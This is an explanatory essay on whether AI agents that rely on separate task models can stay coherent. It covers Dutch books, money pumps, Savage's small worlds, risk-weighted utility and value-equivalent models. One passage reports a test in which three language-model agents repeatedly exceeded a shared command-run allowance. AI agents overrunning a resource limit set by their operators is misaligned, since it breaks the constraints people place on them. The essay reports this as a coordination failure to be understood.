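# Coherence of AI agents that act on separate task models instead of one world model

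## Task models, world models and what coherence requires

In textbook decision theory, a rational agent bases every decision on the same set of probabilities, which covers everything it is unsure about, and the same ranking of the outcomes it might bring about. Few real agents work like this. A company forecasts fuel prices to buy fuel and competitors' behaviour to set its own prices, and may never combine the two forecasts in one calculation. An agent that uses a separate model for each task can still avoid combinations of choices that leave it worse off however the world turns out, provided that the models are jointly consistent. Checking each model by itself will not establish that they are.

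### A firm with three models

A *task model* contains only the variables, actions and outcomes that the agent considers necessary for one task. A *global world model* covers every variable the agent acts on and has a single *joint distribution*, which gives a probability for every combination of their values. Summing a joint distribution over some of its variables gives the *marginal* distribution of the rest. For example, if fuel is either expensive or cheap, and the probability of high demand is 30% with expensive fuel and 25% with cheap fuel in the joint distribution, the marginal probability of high demand is 55%. The *context* is the occasion, wording or task that determines which model the agent uses.

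Consider a firm that leaves three kinds of decision to one software agent, which has a task model for each.

| Task model | Variables it covers | Variable it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Fuel price, demand | Rival's price |
| Pricing | Demand, rival's price | Fuel price |
| Hedging | Fuel price, rival's price | Demand |

Each of the three task models covers a different pair of the three variables, so every variable appears in two models. If each variable can only be high or low, each task model is a table of four probabilities. The global world model would be a table of eight, but the agent does not have it.

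Researchers use the phrase "world model" for several different things. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that in computer vision it often means a generator of video or 3D scenes, while agents use world models to anticipate the consequences of candidate actions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, formally defines the second kind as a pair consisting of a probability distribution that relates the hidden states of the world to what the agent observes, and a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and the agent's action. Together with a rule for choosing actions, the pair assigns a probability to every possible course of events. By this definition, the firm's purchasing model could count as a world model of a very small world, but the firm lacks a world model with global coverage.

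There are good reasons to do without a joint distribution. Its table doubles in size with every two-valued variable, so thirty variables need more than a billion entries. Assuming that some variables have no direct bearing on others can shrink the table, but someone has to know which ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to formalising good reasoning, argues that an agent that is part of its environment is smaller than that environment and so cannot, even in principle, store an accurate and detailed model of it. This argument rules out a faithful copy of the world but still allows a coarse joint distribution over the few dozen quantities a firm acts on. For an agent like the one in the example, the obstacle is more likely to be cost and inconvenience.

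### Three tests of coherence

Beliefs are coherent if they agree with a single probability distribution, and choices are coherent if they agree with a single ranking of outcomes and risks. An agent with incoherent beliefs or choices may be *exploitable*. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales calls an agent exploitable if someone could offer it a series of trades that guarantees the loss of something it values. In a slightly wider sense, an agent is exploitable if it fails any of the following tests.

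The test for beliefs is the *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together lose money in every possible case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its article on Bayesian epistemology, gives an example. An agent has confidence 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation, so it will pay 51 cents for a $1 bet on each. It spends $1.02 on the two bets and gets back exactly $1 whether or not the claim is true.

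The general result needs a standard form of bet, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes in its main article on the subject from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The agent pays *qS* for a bet that returns the stake *S* if a claim is true and nothing otherwise, so it gains *S* − *qS* or loses *qS*. The number *q* is the betting quotient. De Finetti identified an agent's degree of belief in the claim with this number, on the understanding that the agent regards the price as fair and would take either side of the bet. The axioms of probability require that every quotient lie between 0 and 1, that a claim which must be true get 1, and that the quotient for "one or the other" of two incompatible claims equal the sum of their separate quotients. Two theorems connect the axioms with betting:

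- *The Dutch book theorem.* If a set of betting quotients violates the axioms, there is a set of bets at those quotients that guarantees a net loss to one side.
- *The converse theorem.* If a set of betting quotients obeys the axioms, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss to either side.

De Finetti called beliefs "coherent" if they are not vulnerable to any Dutch book, which is where the term comes from. The encyclopedia credits Lehman and Kemeny with independently proving the converse in 1955.

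Both theorems apply to a list of prices however it was produced, so they apply to an agent with several models. The list need not cover every proposition, because in the geometric version used in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026), any list of prices that no single joint distribution could generate admits a Dutch book. If no single table of eight probabilities could yield the prices from the firm's three models, there is a Dutch book against the firm, even if each model is coherent within its own table of four.

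The "sure loss" in these theorems occurs only if someone offers the bets and the agent accepts them. A bookmaker who took the opposite side of each bet would give the same agent a sure gain. The converse theorem holds only for restricted kinds of betting, such as a finite number of bets. It is also false if "sure" is read carelessly, since an agent that is less than certain of a truth everyone else knows can lose to them every time. The argument from the theorems to a requirement on beliefs also assumes that an agent which finds each of two bets fair will find the pair fair. One can dispute this for an agent that looks at the pair before accepting. The assumption naturally describes an agent with separate task models, because nothing in that agent evaluates the pair.

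The test for preferences is the *money pump*, a sequence of trades, each acceptable when offered, that leaves the agent worse off than when it began. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, it pays a little to swap A for C, a little more to swap C for B, and a little more to swap B for A. It then has A again but has made three payments. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a version in which an academic with three possible job contracts pays a dean $20 for each exchange and ends up with the original offer, $60 poorer.

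The academic loses because of what Gustafsson calls myopic choice, assessing each choice as if it were the only one the agent would ever make. Someone who saw all three offers coming would reason backwards from the last, accept C, refuse the next trade and lose nothing of consequence. (Gustafsson also constructs other money pumps that exploit agents with foresight.) But this foresight requires a model that includes the later offers, and a task model built for the present trade leaves them out. An agent with separate models is therefore liable to choose myopically even if it reasons well within each one.

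*Dominance* is the test for combined choices. A combination is dominated if some other available combination is better for every agent that prefers more to less. Suppose the price of fuel has an even chance of rising by the end of the year. In each of two tasks, the agent chooses between a sure $40 and a bet. The first bet pays $100 if the price rises, and the second pays $100 if it doesn't. A cautious agent may reasonably take the sure $40 both times, for a total of $80. But the two bets together always pay $100, so taking the sure $40 twice is dominated.

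This agent is certain to do worse than it could have done, even though nothing is wrong with its probabilities, its preferences are not circular, and it makes money. Dominance is in this respect the broadest of the tests, because an agent caught in a Dutch book or a money pump has also chosen a dominated combination. The first could have refused all the bets, and the second could have kept A.

### Where separate models conflict

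An agent's models can conflict over beliefs, values and attitudes to risk, and choices made at different times. It helps to distinguish these conflicts because an agent can be fully consistent in one area and exploitable in another.

The simplest conflict of belief occurs when two task models assign different probabilities to the same value of a shared variable. For example, if the purchasing model gave high demand a probability of 60% and the pricing model gave it 50%, an outsider could sell the firm a bet that pays $1 if demand is high for 60 cents in the purchasing context, then buy it back for 50 cents in the pricing context. The firm would lose 10 cents whether or not demand was high.

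Models can also conflict when they have no question in common. In Kotawala's example, one component of an AI agent puts a Republican victory at 0.6 and another puts a Democratic victory at 0.6. In an experiment, he had four language-model specialists each estimate the chance that one sector would produce the largest US stock-market debut by an AI start-up in 2026. The four sectors covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have summed to 1, but they summed to 2.50 because each specialist was shown only its own sector and not that the four were exhaustive. An agent willing to bet at those prices would pay $2.50 for four bets that together return $1. Kotawala also proves a general condition for systems in which each component answers its own questions and a coordinator only collects the answers. Coherent components guarantee a coherent whole, whatever their answers, if and only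 if no logical constraint links the questions of different components beyond the constraints within each component. Tasks in one firm will rarely meet this condition.

The firm's three models can also conflict in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose they agree on the marginal distribution of each variable, so nobody can exploit a disagreement about demand alone. The purchasing model may still associate expensive fuel with high demand, the pricing model high demand with a high rival price, and the hedging model expensive fuel with a *low* rival price. A single joint distribution can fit all three associations if they are weak, but not if they are strong enough, because the first two would then mean that expensive fuel usually comes with a high rival price, which contradicts the third. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a preprint from the company Tote AI, gives an example with the same structure,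 in which three agents record the length of one beam in different units. One conversion divides by 25 instead of 25.4. The result looks plausible to the two agents involved, but a length of 1 metre becomes 1.016 metres after being converted through all three units and back to the first. Heng notes that agreement on every overlap between models is sufficient for coherence when the overlaps form no loop, but the firm's models do form one.

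Models may agree on every probability and still differ in *values*. Suppose a day's delay in a delivery costs $500 in the purchasing model and $2,000 in the pricing model. The firm will then accept the delay for a $600 discount when it uses the first model and pay $1,900 to remove it when it uses the second, ending up with the original delivery date and $1,300 less. Models can also differ in *attitudes to risk*. The firm might pay $5 to get rid of an exposure when it uses the hedging model, then take it back in return for $2 when it uses the purchasing model. Making every model equally cautious is not enough for coherence. The agent that twice took the sure $40 was incoherent even though it had the same attitude to risk in both tasks.

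One could reply to the delivery example that late deliveries in different contexts are really different outcomes. Sometimes this is right, and then there is no conflict. But there must be some limit on how finely outcomes can be distinguished. Gustafsson points out, in connection with preferences, that without such a limit any sequence of choices would pass as rational, because one could always describe the outcomes so that the violation disappeared. Gustafsson's own rule is to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. For the firm, the substantive question is whether anything about the two contexts justifies caring more about punctuality in one of them.

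Conflicts *over time* arise because contexts come one after another. Suppose the firm can hold any one of three supply contracts, A, B and C. It compares A with B using its purchasing model and prefers A because it is cheaper. It compares B with C using its pricing model and prefers B because its volumes follow demand. It compares C with A using its hedging model and prefers C because its terms follow the rival's price. The firm's preferences form a cycle even though no single model contains one, so a supplier who brings up the comparisons in the right order can collect a fee on each exchange.

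Losses of this kind can occur without an opponent. Heng reports a test in which three language-model agents, a planner, an executor and a verifier, shared an allowance of 20 command runs. The team exceeded this limit in all five trials. Each agent had a good reason for each run it used, but none was responsible for the total.

### A model the agent lacks and a model its behaviour lacks

"The agent has no global world model" can mean that the agent has no *explicit* global model, i.e. it neither stores nor consults a joint distribution over all its variables. It can also mean that the agent's *behaviour encodes* none, i.e. no single joint distribution would reproduce what it does across all its contexts. The firm's agent has no explicit global model by construction, but whether its behaviour encodes one depends on the numbers in its three tables.

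The behavioural sense is the one that matters for Dutch books. If the three tables are marginals of some joint distribution, the converse theorem protects the firm as well as if it had computed every price from that distribution. The forum essay *Agency and Coherence* makes a similar point with arithmetic. No human can check each statement about numbers against all the numbers, yet people's statements about numbers can agree with one another, because bounded creatures sometimes manage to obey local relations that add up to global coherence. But Kotawala's four specialists had no such relation to obey, since they had no information that their sectors belonged to one list.

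Behaviour can encode more than one global model. A joint distribution over three two-valued variables has seven independent numbers, and tables for the three pairs fix six of them. A coherent firm would therefore be consistent with a range of global models that differ in how all three variables vary together. Bets on pairs of variables would not distinguish these models, and no task model can price a bet on all three.

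Several theorems work in the opposite direction, deriving a model from an agent's competence. Levine presents one that recovers a causal model of the environment from the choices of an agent that keeps performing well when its environment is altered. He notes that it does not show how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) derives a partial model from competence over a limited set of tasks. By contrast, an engineer who inspected the firm's agent and found three small tables would know that it had no explicit global model, but would still have to check whether the tables were consistent with one.

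## When a small decision problem gives the same answer as the full one

Even if an agent's task models all fit one joint distribution, the best act in a task model may not be the best act in the global world model, because the task model leaves out things that may affect how good its outcomes are. The statistician Leonard Savage described this problem in the book that gave modern expected utility theory its standard form, but he left part of it unsolved.

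### Small worlds and grand worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage analyses decisions using three terms. A *state* is a description of the world that omits nothing relevant. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person deciding. An *act* assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet in the state "good" and no omelet in the state "rotten". The *expected utility* of an act is the average value of its consequences, weighted by the probabilities of the states. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his postulates ranks acts by their expected utility, for some set of probabilities and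 values.

A small world is made from a larger one by ignoring distinctions between states. Suppose a cook has a dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, and cares only about the one brown egg. "The brown egg is rotten" is a single state of the small world, but it covers 2,048 states in the world of the whole dozen, one for each possible combination of good and rotten among the other eleven eggs. The largest world is the *grand world*, in which a person makes only one decision, how to live, and the states describe everything relevant to it.

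Consequences also lose detail in a small world. Savage imagines a man named Jones who can buy a sedan or a convertible for $1,000, or keep his money. The simplest analysis treats these as three certain results. But the convertible is worth more if Jones gets a long vacation somewhere warm, the cash is worth more if someone in his family falls ill, and either car is a good purchase if prices are about to rise. Savage concludes that "a small-world consequence is a grand-world act". Owning the convertible is a gamble whose result depends on the state of the larger world. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, illustrates this with Shafer's refinement of the omelet problem in *Savage Revisited* (1986). If a guest can taste whether eggs are less than 36 hours old, "six-egg omelet" divides into a better and a worse outcome.

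### Why Savage confined his theory to small worlds

Savage sums up the grand-world approach with the proverb "look before you leap". Taken to its limit, the approach would require a person to choose one policy for the rest of life in the light of every possible state. He calls this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human ability, and adds that nobody could even plan a picnic that way. People therefore confine their attention to a world small enough to analyse. Savage could not give criteria for choosing that world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience.

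Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, gives a deeper reason for restricting Savage's theory to small worlds. Savage's postulates require a person's decisions to be consistent with one another but do not require the underlying probabilities to be accurate. In Binmore's reconstruction, consistency is valuable because of the work needed to reach it. The person imagines each course that future evidence might take, asks what they would believe after it, and revises these snap judgements until they agree. A person can finish this work only in a small world. In a larger one, something nobody had considered may happen, as in the credit crunch of 2007–2008, and the person may then have to revise the list of states. Binmore also points out that physicists keep both quantum theory and relativity, which are inconsistent where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its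 own domain. The same reasoning could justify an agent's use of separate task models, at least while nobody can profit by trading against the inconsistency between them.

Binmore reports Savage as saying that it would be ridiculous to apply his own theory outside a small world. This is somewhat stronger than the original passage, in which Savage objects to planning a whole life at once because it would take too much work. Savage presents small worlds as the way people deal with problems that are too big for them. On his view, an agent with a big problem can carve out a small one and maximise expected utility there, whereas Binmore thinks an agent open to real surprises needs a different theory.

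The philosopher Daniel Greco replies that any other theory would face the same difficulty. *The small world's problem is everyone's problem* (Greco, 2023) responds to advocates of Conviction Narrative Theory, a psychological account of how people use stories to make decisions. Greco accuses them of a double standard, because they fault probabilistic theories for failing in grand worlds but praise their own for its handling of small ones. *Humility and Complexity* (Greco, 2025) supports the general point with Daniel Dennett's parable of three robots. The first pulls a wagon out of a room to save its spare battery, overlooking the bomb on the same wagon. The second is still trying to deduce every side effect of its plan when the bomb explodes. The third runs out of time while listing the implications it should ignore. All three have yes-or-no beliefs rather than probabilities, and they fail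 because they cannot pick out the facts that matter. Greco suggests treating a decision as a two-stage process, in which an agent first constructs a small world and then analyses it with probabilities.

Greco's reply makes it hard to reject expected utility just because agents must apply it to small worlds. But an agent cannot use the reply to check whether its answer in a particular small world is right.

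### The condition for agreement

Suppose a task model contains a coarse outcome *c*, such as "the goods arrive", and a fuller model divides *c* into finer outcomes *x*, such as "the goods arrive and there is a penalty". Let *u*(*x*) be the value of a fine outcome and P(*x* | *a*, *c*) its probability given act *a* and coarse outcome *c*. In the fuller model, the score of act *a* is the sum of P(*x* | *a*) *u*(*x*) over all the fine outcomes. Grouping the terms by coarse outcome turns this into the sum of P(*c* | *a*) *v*(*a*, *c*), where

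*v*(*a*, *c*) = the sum of P(*x* | *a*, *c*) *u*(*x*) over the fine outcomes *x* inside *c*.

A task model gives an act the right score if it assigns the right probability to each coarse outcome and values that outcome at the probability-weighted average value of the finer outcomes inside it. This average may depend on the act. A model that gives "the goods arrive" the same value for every act is therefore reliable only if the average is the same whichever act brought the goods.

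Suppose a firm can use either of two acts to get a delivery. Act 1 succeeds with probability 0.9 and act 2 with probability 0.7. The small model gives delivery a value of 10 and failure a value of 0. It omits a 0.3 chance that delivery by act 1 brings a penalty of 20. The expected penalty is 6, so delivery by act 1 is really worth 4.

| | Chance of delivery | Value in small model | Score in small model | Value with penalty | Score with penalty |
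|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Act 2 | 0.7 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

Act 1 scores higher in the small model, by 9 to 7, while act 2 scores higher in the fuller model, by 7 to 3.6. The firm's probabilities of delivery are correct throughout, but it wrongly assumes that a delivery is worth the same however it comes about.

The omission leads to the wrong choice because it affects the two acts differently. If both acts carried the same risk of a penalty, the scores would be 3.6 and 2.8, and act 1 would still be the better choice. The small model would overvalue both acts but rank them correctly. It would also choose correctly if the chance of a penalty were below one in nine, because act 1 would still score higher. An agent can choose correctly despite its errors as long as they are too small, or too similar across acts, to change which act ranks first.

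The firm can be exploited if it also uses a second task model that includes the penalty. It would pay up to 2 to switch from act 2 to act 1 when using the first model, and up to 3.4 to switch back when using the second. Choosing act 1 does not by itself expose the firm to a sure loss, since the goods may well arrive without a penalty.

Savage found a related problem with probabilities. He calls a small world a *pseudo-microcosm* if it satisfies all his postulates internally, and a *microcosm* if its probabilities and values also match those of the grand world. He proved that a pseudo-microcosm's values always match the grand world's but its probabilities may not, which he found somewhat surprising.

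A two-state version of the delivery case shows how this happens. Suppose a rival's price is equally likely to be high or low, and a delivery is worth 15 if the price is high and 5 if it is low, so the average value is 10. A contract that delivers only if the price is high is worth 0.5 × 15 = 7.5. In a small model where every delivery is worth 10, the contract is worth 7.5 only if the high price has a probability of 0.75. In Savage's formula, the small-world probability of an event is its true probability multiplied by the ratio of the stakes when the event occurs to the average stakes, here 0.5 × 15/10 = 0.75.

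If the firm used a probability of 0.75, it would choose correctly among such contracts, while using the true probability of 0.5 would lead it to undervalue the contract at 5. But 0.75 would be a bad price for a simple cash bet on the rival's price, and it would conflict with any other task model that used 0.5. A probability that works in one task may be wrong in another. Savage thought the danger of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a real one was remote, though he admitted he had no practical test for it. The danger is greater for an agent that moves probabilities between many task models, because it may use the same number in tasks where the stakes depend on the event and in tasks where they do not.

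### Partition invariance

A decision rule is *partition invariant* if it gives the same verdict however finely the outcomes are described. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility has this property. It assigns values to propositions, including propositions about the agent's own acts. The value of a proposition is the average value of the more specific ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that proposition. "The firm takes act 1 and the goods arrive" is a different proposition from "the firm takes act 2 and the goods arrive", so the two can have different values, such as 4 and 10. Splitting either proposition into more specific ones, or merging those again, does not change any proposition's value.

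Jeffrey's weights measure how strongly an act indicates each outcome. James Joyce developed partition-invariant formulations for causal decision theory, where the weights measure what the act would bring about. Savage's formula gives each consequence the same value whichever act leads to it, so it yields the same answer in a coarser description only if the condition for a microcosm holds.

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, examine Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which lacks partition invariance altogether. The theory allows a rational agent to care about how widely a gamble's outcomes are spread as well as about their average. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome. For each better outcome in turn, it adds the improvement over the previous one, multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*)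 = *p*, the total is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives each possible improvement less weight than its probability.

Thoma and Weisberg's simplest example is a gamble with three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 2. For the cautious agent its value is

0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9.

Now merge the two worst outcomes into one. The merged outcome is an even chance of 0 or 1, which the same rule values at (1/2)² = 1/4. The coarser gamble pays 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, so its value is

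1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9.

The gamble and the agent's caution are the same in both calculations, but the value has fallen by 1/9. Ordinary expected utility gives 1 for both descriptions. A risk-weighted agent that uses a coarse model in one context and a fine one in another could therefore sell the gamble for 0.45 in the first context and buy it back for 0.55 in the second, losing 0.10 for certain.

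Buchak accepts that the theory is sensitive to description and says that it applies only to final outcomes, described finely enough to include everything the agent cares about. This creates a problem for the main evidence for the theory, a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain (A) to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing (B). Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million (C) to an 11% chance of $1 million (D). No expected utility maximiser can have both preferences, but the cautious rule permits them. If the three prizes have values of 0, 1 and 2, the rule gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0.9901. It gives C a value of 0.02 and D a value of 0.0121.

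These figures treat $1 million as a final outcome. Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale where $1 million is worth 1. The rule then gives A about 0.887 and B about 0.900, so the supposedly cautious agent takes the gamble, though it still prefers C to D. They recovered the usual preferences only by making the curves implausibly narrow or by setting the agent's caution very precisely. They searched only some families of risk functions and life prospects, and they acknowledge that others may do better.

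An agent that has only task models never represents final outcomes, so by Buchak's standard it could not apply her risk-weighted theory correctly to anything. Thoma and Weisberg suggest that such an agent would do better to use ordinary expected utility in its small worlds, even if the risk-weighted theory were true. They rely on Buchak's own observation that, under plausible assumptions, the two theories recommend nearly the same choices in the grand world. Their recommendations can differ widely in a small world.

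### Omitted correlations that look like unusual preferences

An observer who sees an agent's choices only in small-world terms can also misread them. Savage's postulates justify maximising expected utility when the model includes every uncertainty, but people decide in small worlds that omit some. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (*Management Science*, 1992) shows that correlations missing from the small world can make preferences look nonlinear. In ordinary expected utility, if failure is worth nothing, doubling the chance of a prize doubles the value of the gamble. Nonlinear models, such as Buchak's, drop this proportionality.

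To see how an omitted correlation can have this effect, imagine that more reliable suppliers also impose stricter contract terms, so that a delivery from a supplier with reliability *p* is worth 12 − 4*p*. A supplier who delivers half the time then offers 0.5 × 10 = 5, and one who always delivers offers 1 × 8 = 8. Reliability has doubled but the score has risen by only 60%. An observer who knew the delivery rates and nothing about the contracts might conclude that the firm discounts high probabilities. In fact it is maximising expected utility over the full outcomes. (Correlations between gambles that an agent evaluates separately can cause trouble even if it values each one correctly.)

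Departures from expected utility in a narrow task are therefore weak evidence either way about whether an agent is rational, since one could justify almost any pattern of choices by supposing some hidden correlation. To support the claim that the agent is rational, an observer would need independent evidence of the correlation, such as the suppliers' contracts.

### Finding the values without the larger model

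Checking the condition for agreement can require information that the small model omits. The firm, for example, needed the size and probability of the penalty to work out that delivery by act 1 is worth 4. Savage acknowledged the same problem with his own condition, which he thought nobody could verify without taking the grand world "much too seriously". Drechsler cites Shafer's stronger view that nobody can verify whether small-world probabilities match those of the grand world. Shafer regards an expected utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the decision to a gambler's in a game of pure chance and may or may not be convincing.

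An agent can sometimes do without the larger model if it knows that two things are unrelated. Savage's example is a lottery in which someone draws numbered tickets from a drum. The numbers don't affect what a car is worth to the winner, so the car can have the same value whichever ticket wins. Similarly, a firm may know that its choice of carrier can't affect the terms of a contract, even if it doesn't know the probability of anything in the contract. It can then use the same value for delivery by either carrier, as far as those terms are concerned.

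Another substitute is for the firm to record what each delivery by act 1 was eventually worth. The average of these records estimates *v*(*a*, *c*) directly, even if the firm does not know that penalties exist, as long as the records include their cost. After 100 deliveries the average will usually be within about 1 of the true value of 4, and so well below the 7.8 at which the two acts would tie. Binmore describes a similar practice in statistics, where Bayesians start from whatever probabilities have worked well in similar problems. He regards this history as an imperfect substitute for working through every contingency in advance.

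The firm has to keep separate records for each act. Suppose it tries both acts equally often and pools the results. The average delivery is then worth about 6.6, which is correct for the pool, but a model that uses this figure for both acts still ranks act 1 higher, at 6.0 against 4.6. The records also have to include the cost of the penalty, which may be missing if another department pays it months later. They contain no information about an act the firm has never tried.

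Huttegger (2017), in *Inductive Learning in Small and Large Worlds*, argues that Bayesian methods can work with whatever information a learner has, even if it is incomplete. But a learning rule that is sound relative to that information may not be rational in a larger context. This matters when losses are rare. A penalty of 20,000 with a probability of 0.0003 costs the same 6 per delivery on average as the penalty in the example, but a run of 100 deliveries has a 97% chance of containing no penalty. The firm's records would then show deliveries worth 10, and it could learn of the risk only from another source, such as the contract.

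## Building a model for one task

Savage left the choice of a small world to judgement and experience. Researchers in machine learning and cognitive science have since proposed explicit procedures for choosing one. Each of the four procedures below can produce a good model for one task, but none compares that model with the agent's others.

### Keeping what affects value

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns to act from the rewards it receives. The standard description of its environment lists the states, the actions, and, for each action in each state, the reward and the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *value* of a policy in a state is the average total reward the agent collects by following the policy from that state, with later rewards counting for less.

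A planning algorithm can find these values by starting with a guess *v* and improving it repeatedly. Each improvement, known as a Bellman update, replaces *v*(*s*) with the average of

*r* + γ*v*(*s*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor below 1. The average covers the actions the policy might choose and the states that might follow.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argues that a model for this kind of planning only has to produce the correct updates. Given a set of policies and a set of functions *v*, a model is *value equivalent* to the environment if it gives the same update as the environment for every policy and function in those sets. The paper's method takes the two sets and a sample of observed transitions, and searches for the model whose updates differ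 least from those computed from the sample. It returns rewards and transition probabilities that a planner can use.

Suppose each state records whether a firm's warehouse is stocked or empty and whether a currency the firm never uses is strong or weak. A stocked warehouse has a value of 50 and an empty one 40, regardless of the currency. An order fills an empty warehouse with probability 0.9 and brings no immediate reward. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the update for ordering is 0.9 × (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 40) = 44.1. The update is the same whatever probability the model gives to a strong currency, so the firm can drop the currency from this model.

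It can no longer do so if the set of functions includes one that depends on the currency. For a function that equals 1 when the currency is strong and 0 when it is weak, the update is 0.9 times the model's probability of a strong currency, so the model has to get that probability right. Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of value-equivalent models shrinks as the sets grow, until only the true model remains. With ten states, two actions and known rewards, the transition probabilities contain 180 free numbers. Two suitably independent policies and five independent functions leave at most 100 of them free, and two policies and ten functions leave none.

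Value equivalence can create conflicts between task models when each model has limited capacity. In an example adapted from one of the paper's proofs, a model of next month's fuel price can store only one number, the chance that the price stays the same, and must split the remaining probability equally between a rise and a fall.

| | Unchanged | Rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
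| Maximum likelihood | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value equivalent, if only a rise matters | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a model, picks the number that makes the observed data most probable. In a task where only a rise matters, the value-equivalent model is exact and the maximum-likelihood model is not. In a second task, which depends only on whether the price stays the same, the value-equivalent model is the one in the middle row. Each value-equivalent model is exactly right about the one thing its task depends on, but the firm would price a $1 bet on a rise at 40 cents in one context and 25 cents in the other, and an outsider could take 15 cents from it for certain.

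The method works well within a single task. Grimm and colleagues compared it with maximum likelihood in a grid of four rooms, a game of catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. They trained each model on data from random actions, then used a planner to derive a policy from it. In the first two environments, when the set included true value functions, value-equivalent models led to better policies at every model capacity tested, and their advantage was largest at the lowest capacity. They also led to better policies in pole balancing.

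*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement so that a model must give the right final value for each policy in the set but may get individual updates wrong. Many inaccurate models then qualify, even if the set contains every policy. The best policy in any of these models is also best in the real environment, provided the set contains every deterministic policy, i.e. every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. If the set omits the only optimal policy, the model may undervalue it and the planner may choose a worse one. An agent with a short list of policies therefore has to know roughly which ones are worth evaluating before it has a model to evaluate them with.

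### Keeping the actions that can work

An agent can also simplify a model by leaving out actions. An *affordance* is an action that can achieve its intended effect in a given state. For example, picking up a block is an affordance for a robot when its gripper is next to the block and nothing is on top of the block, but not when the robot is across the room. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* presents a way to build a *partial model*, which makes predictions only for affordances.

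An action is an affordance if two probability distributions over the possible courses of events, the one the agent intends the action to produce and the one it actually produces, differ by less than a chosen limit. For an agent with many tasks, this must hold with high probability in a task drawn at random. In practice, the method starts with a description of the current state in words and a few general rules, such as that a block can be moved only if nothing is on top of it. A language model lists the actions these rules permit, and a language model then predicts the result of each. A search procedure uses these predictions to try sequences of actions and returns the action with the highest average reward.

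Choosing from a short list of affordances can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs to solve a task. Suppose only one sequence of *L* actions solves the task and the agent tries sequences at random. It needs *n*^*L* attempts on average if it chooses from *n* actions at each step, and *k*^*L* if it chooses from a list of *k* affordances. With 20 actions, 4 affordances and a sequence of 5, the average falls from 3,200,000 attempts to 1,024. But the agent will never find a solution that needs an action missing from the list.

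The proposed remedy is for the agent to choose an unlisted action with a small probability ε at each step. If one of the five necessary actions is missing from the list, the best ε is 0.2 and the agent needs 50,000 attempts on average. The agent does not know the best ε in advance, so before each attempt it draws one at random from 2*L* + 3 evenly spaced values. The paper proves that this takes at most *e*(2*L* + 3) times as many attempts as the best ε would, where *e* is about 2.718. In the example this factor is about 35, so the agent would need at most 36,000 attempts with a complete list and 1.8 million with one action missing. With two missing, the bound rises to about 17 million, and a saving over using the full set of actions is no longer guaranteed.

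The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. Each search was limited to four simulations, and the figures are averages over four runs. The results with three blocks were as follows.

| | Search score | Simulations | Language-model calls | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0 | more than 4 | 40 | more than 10 |
| Partial model | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
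| Partial model with a correct list of affordances | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

The partial model found rewards that the full model missed, but it needed slightly more calls to the language model. Only the correct list, which came from a hand-written program, reduced the number of calls in the search. With seven blocks, the policy from the full model earned an average reward of −0.84, and the policy from the partial model earned 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.62. Four runs are too few to measure the advantage precisely.

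In another test, a perfect simulator replaced the language model's predictions, but errors in the list of affordances still made the search fail badly when its budget was small.

### Trading the plan against the size of the model

Both of these methods need someone to specify in advance what matters, as a set of functions or a set of rules. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, instead give a formula that scores any simplification. They treat a task as a collection of causes and effects, such as "walking into the couch stops you". A *construal* *c* is a subset of these, and π<sub>c</sub> is the best plan for someone who acts as if the subset were everything. The value of representing the task this way is

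VOR(*c*) = *U*(π<sub>c</sub>) − *C*(*c*).

*U*(π<sub>c</sub>) is how well the plan does in the *real* task, and *C*(*c*) is the number of causes and effects in the construal.

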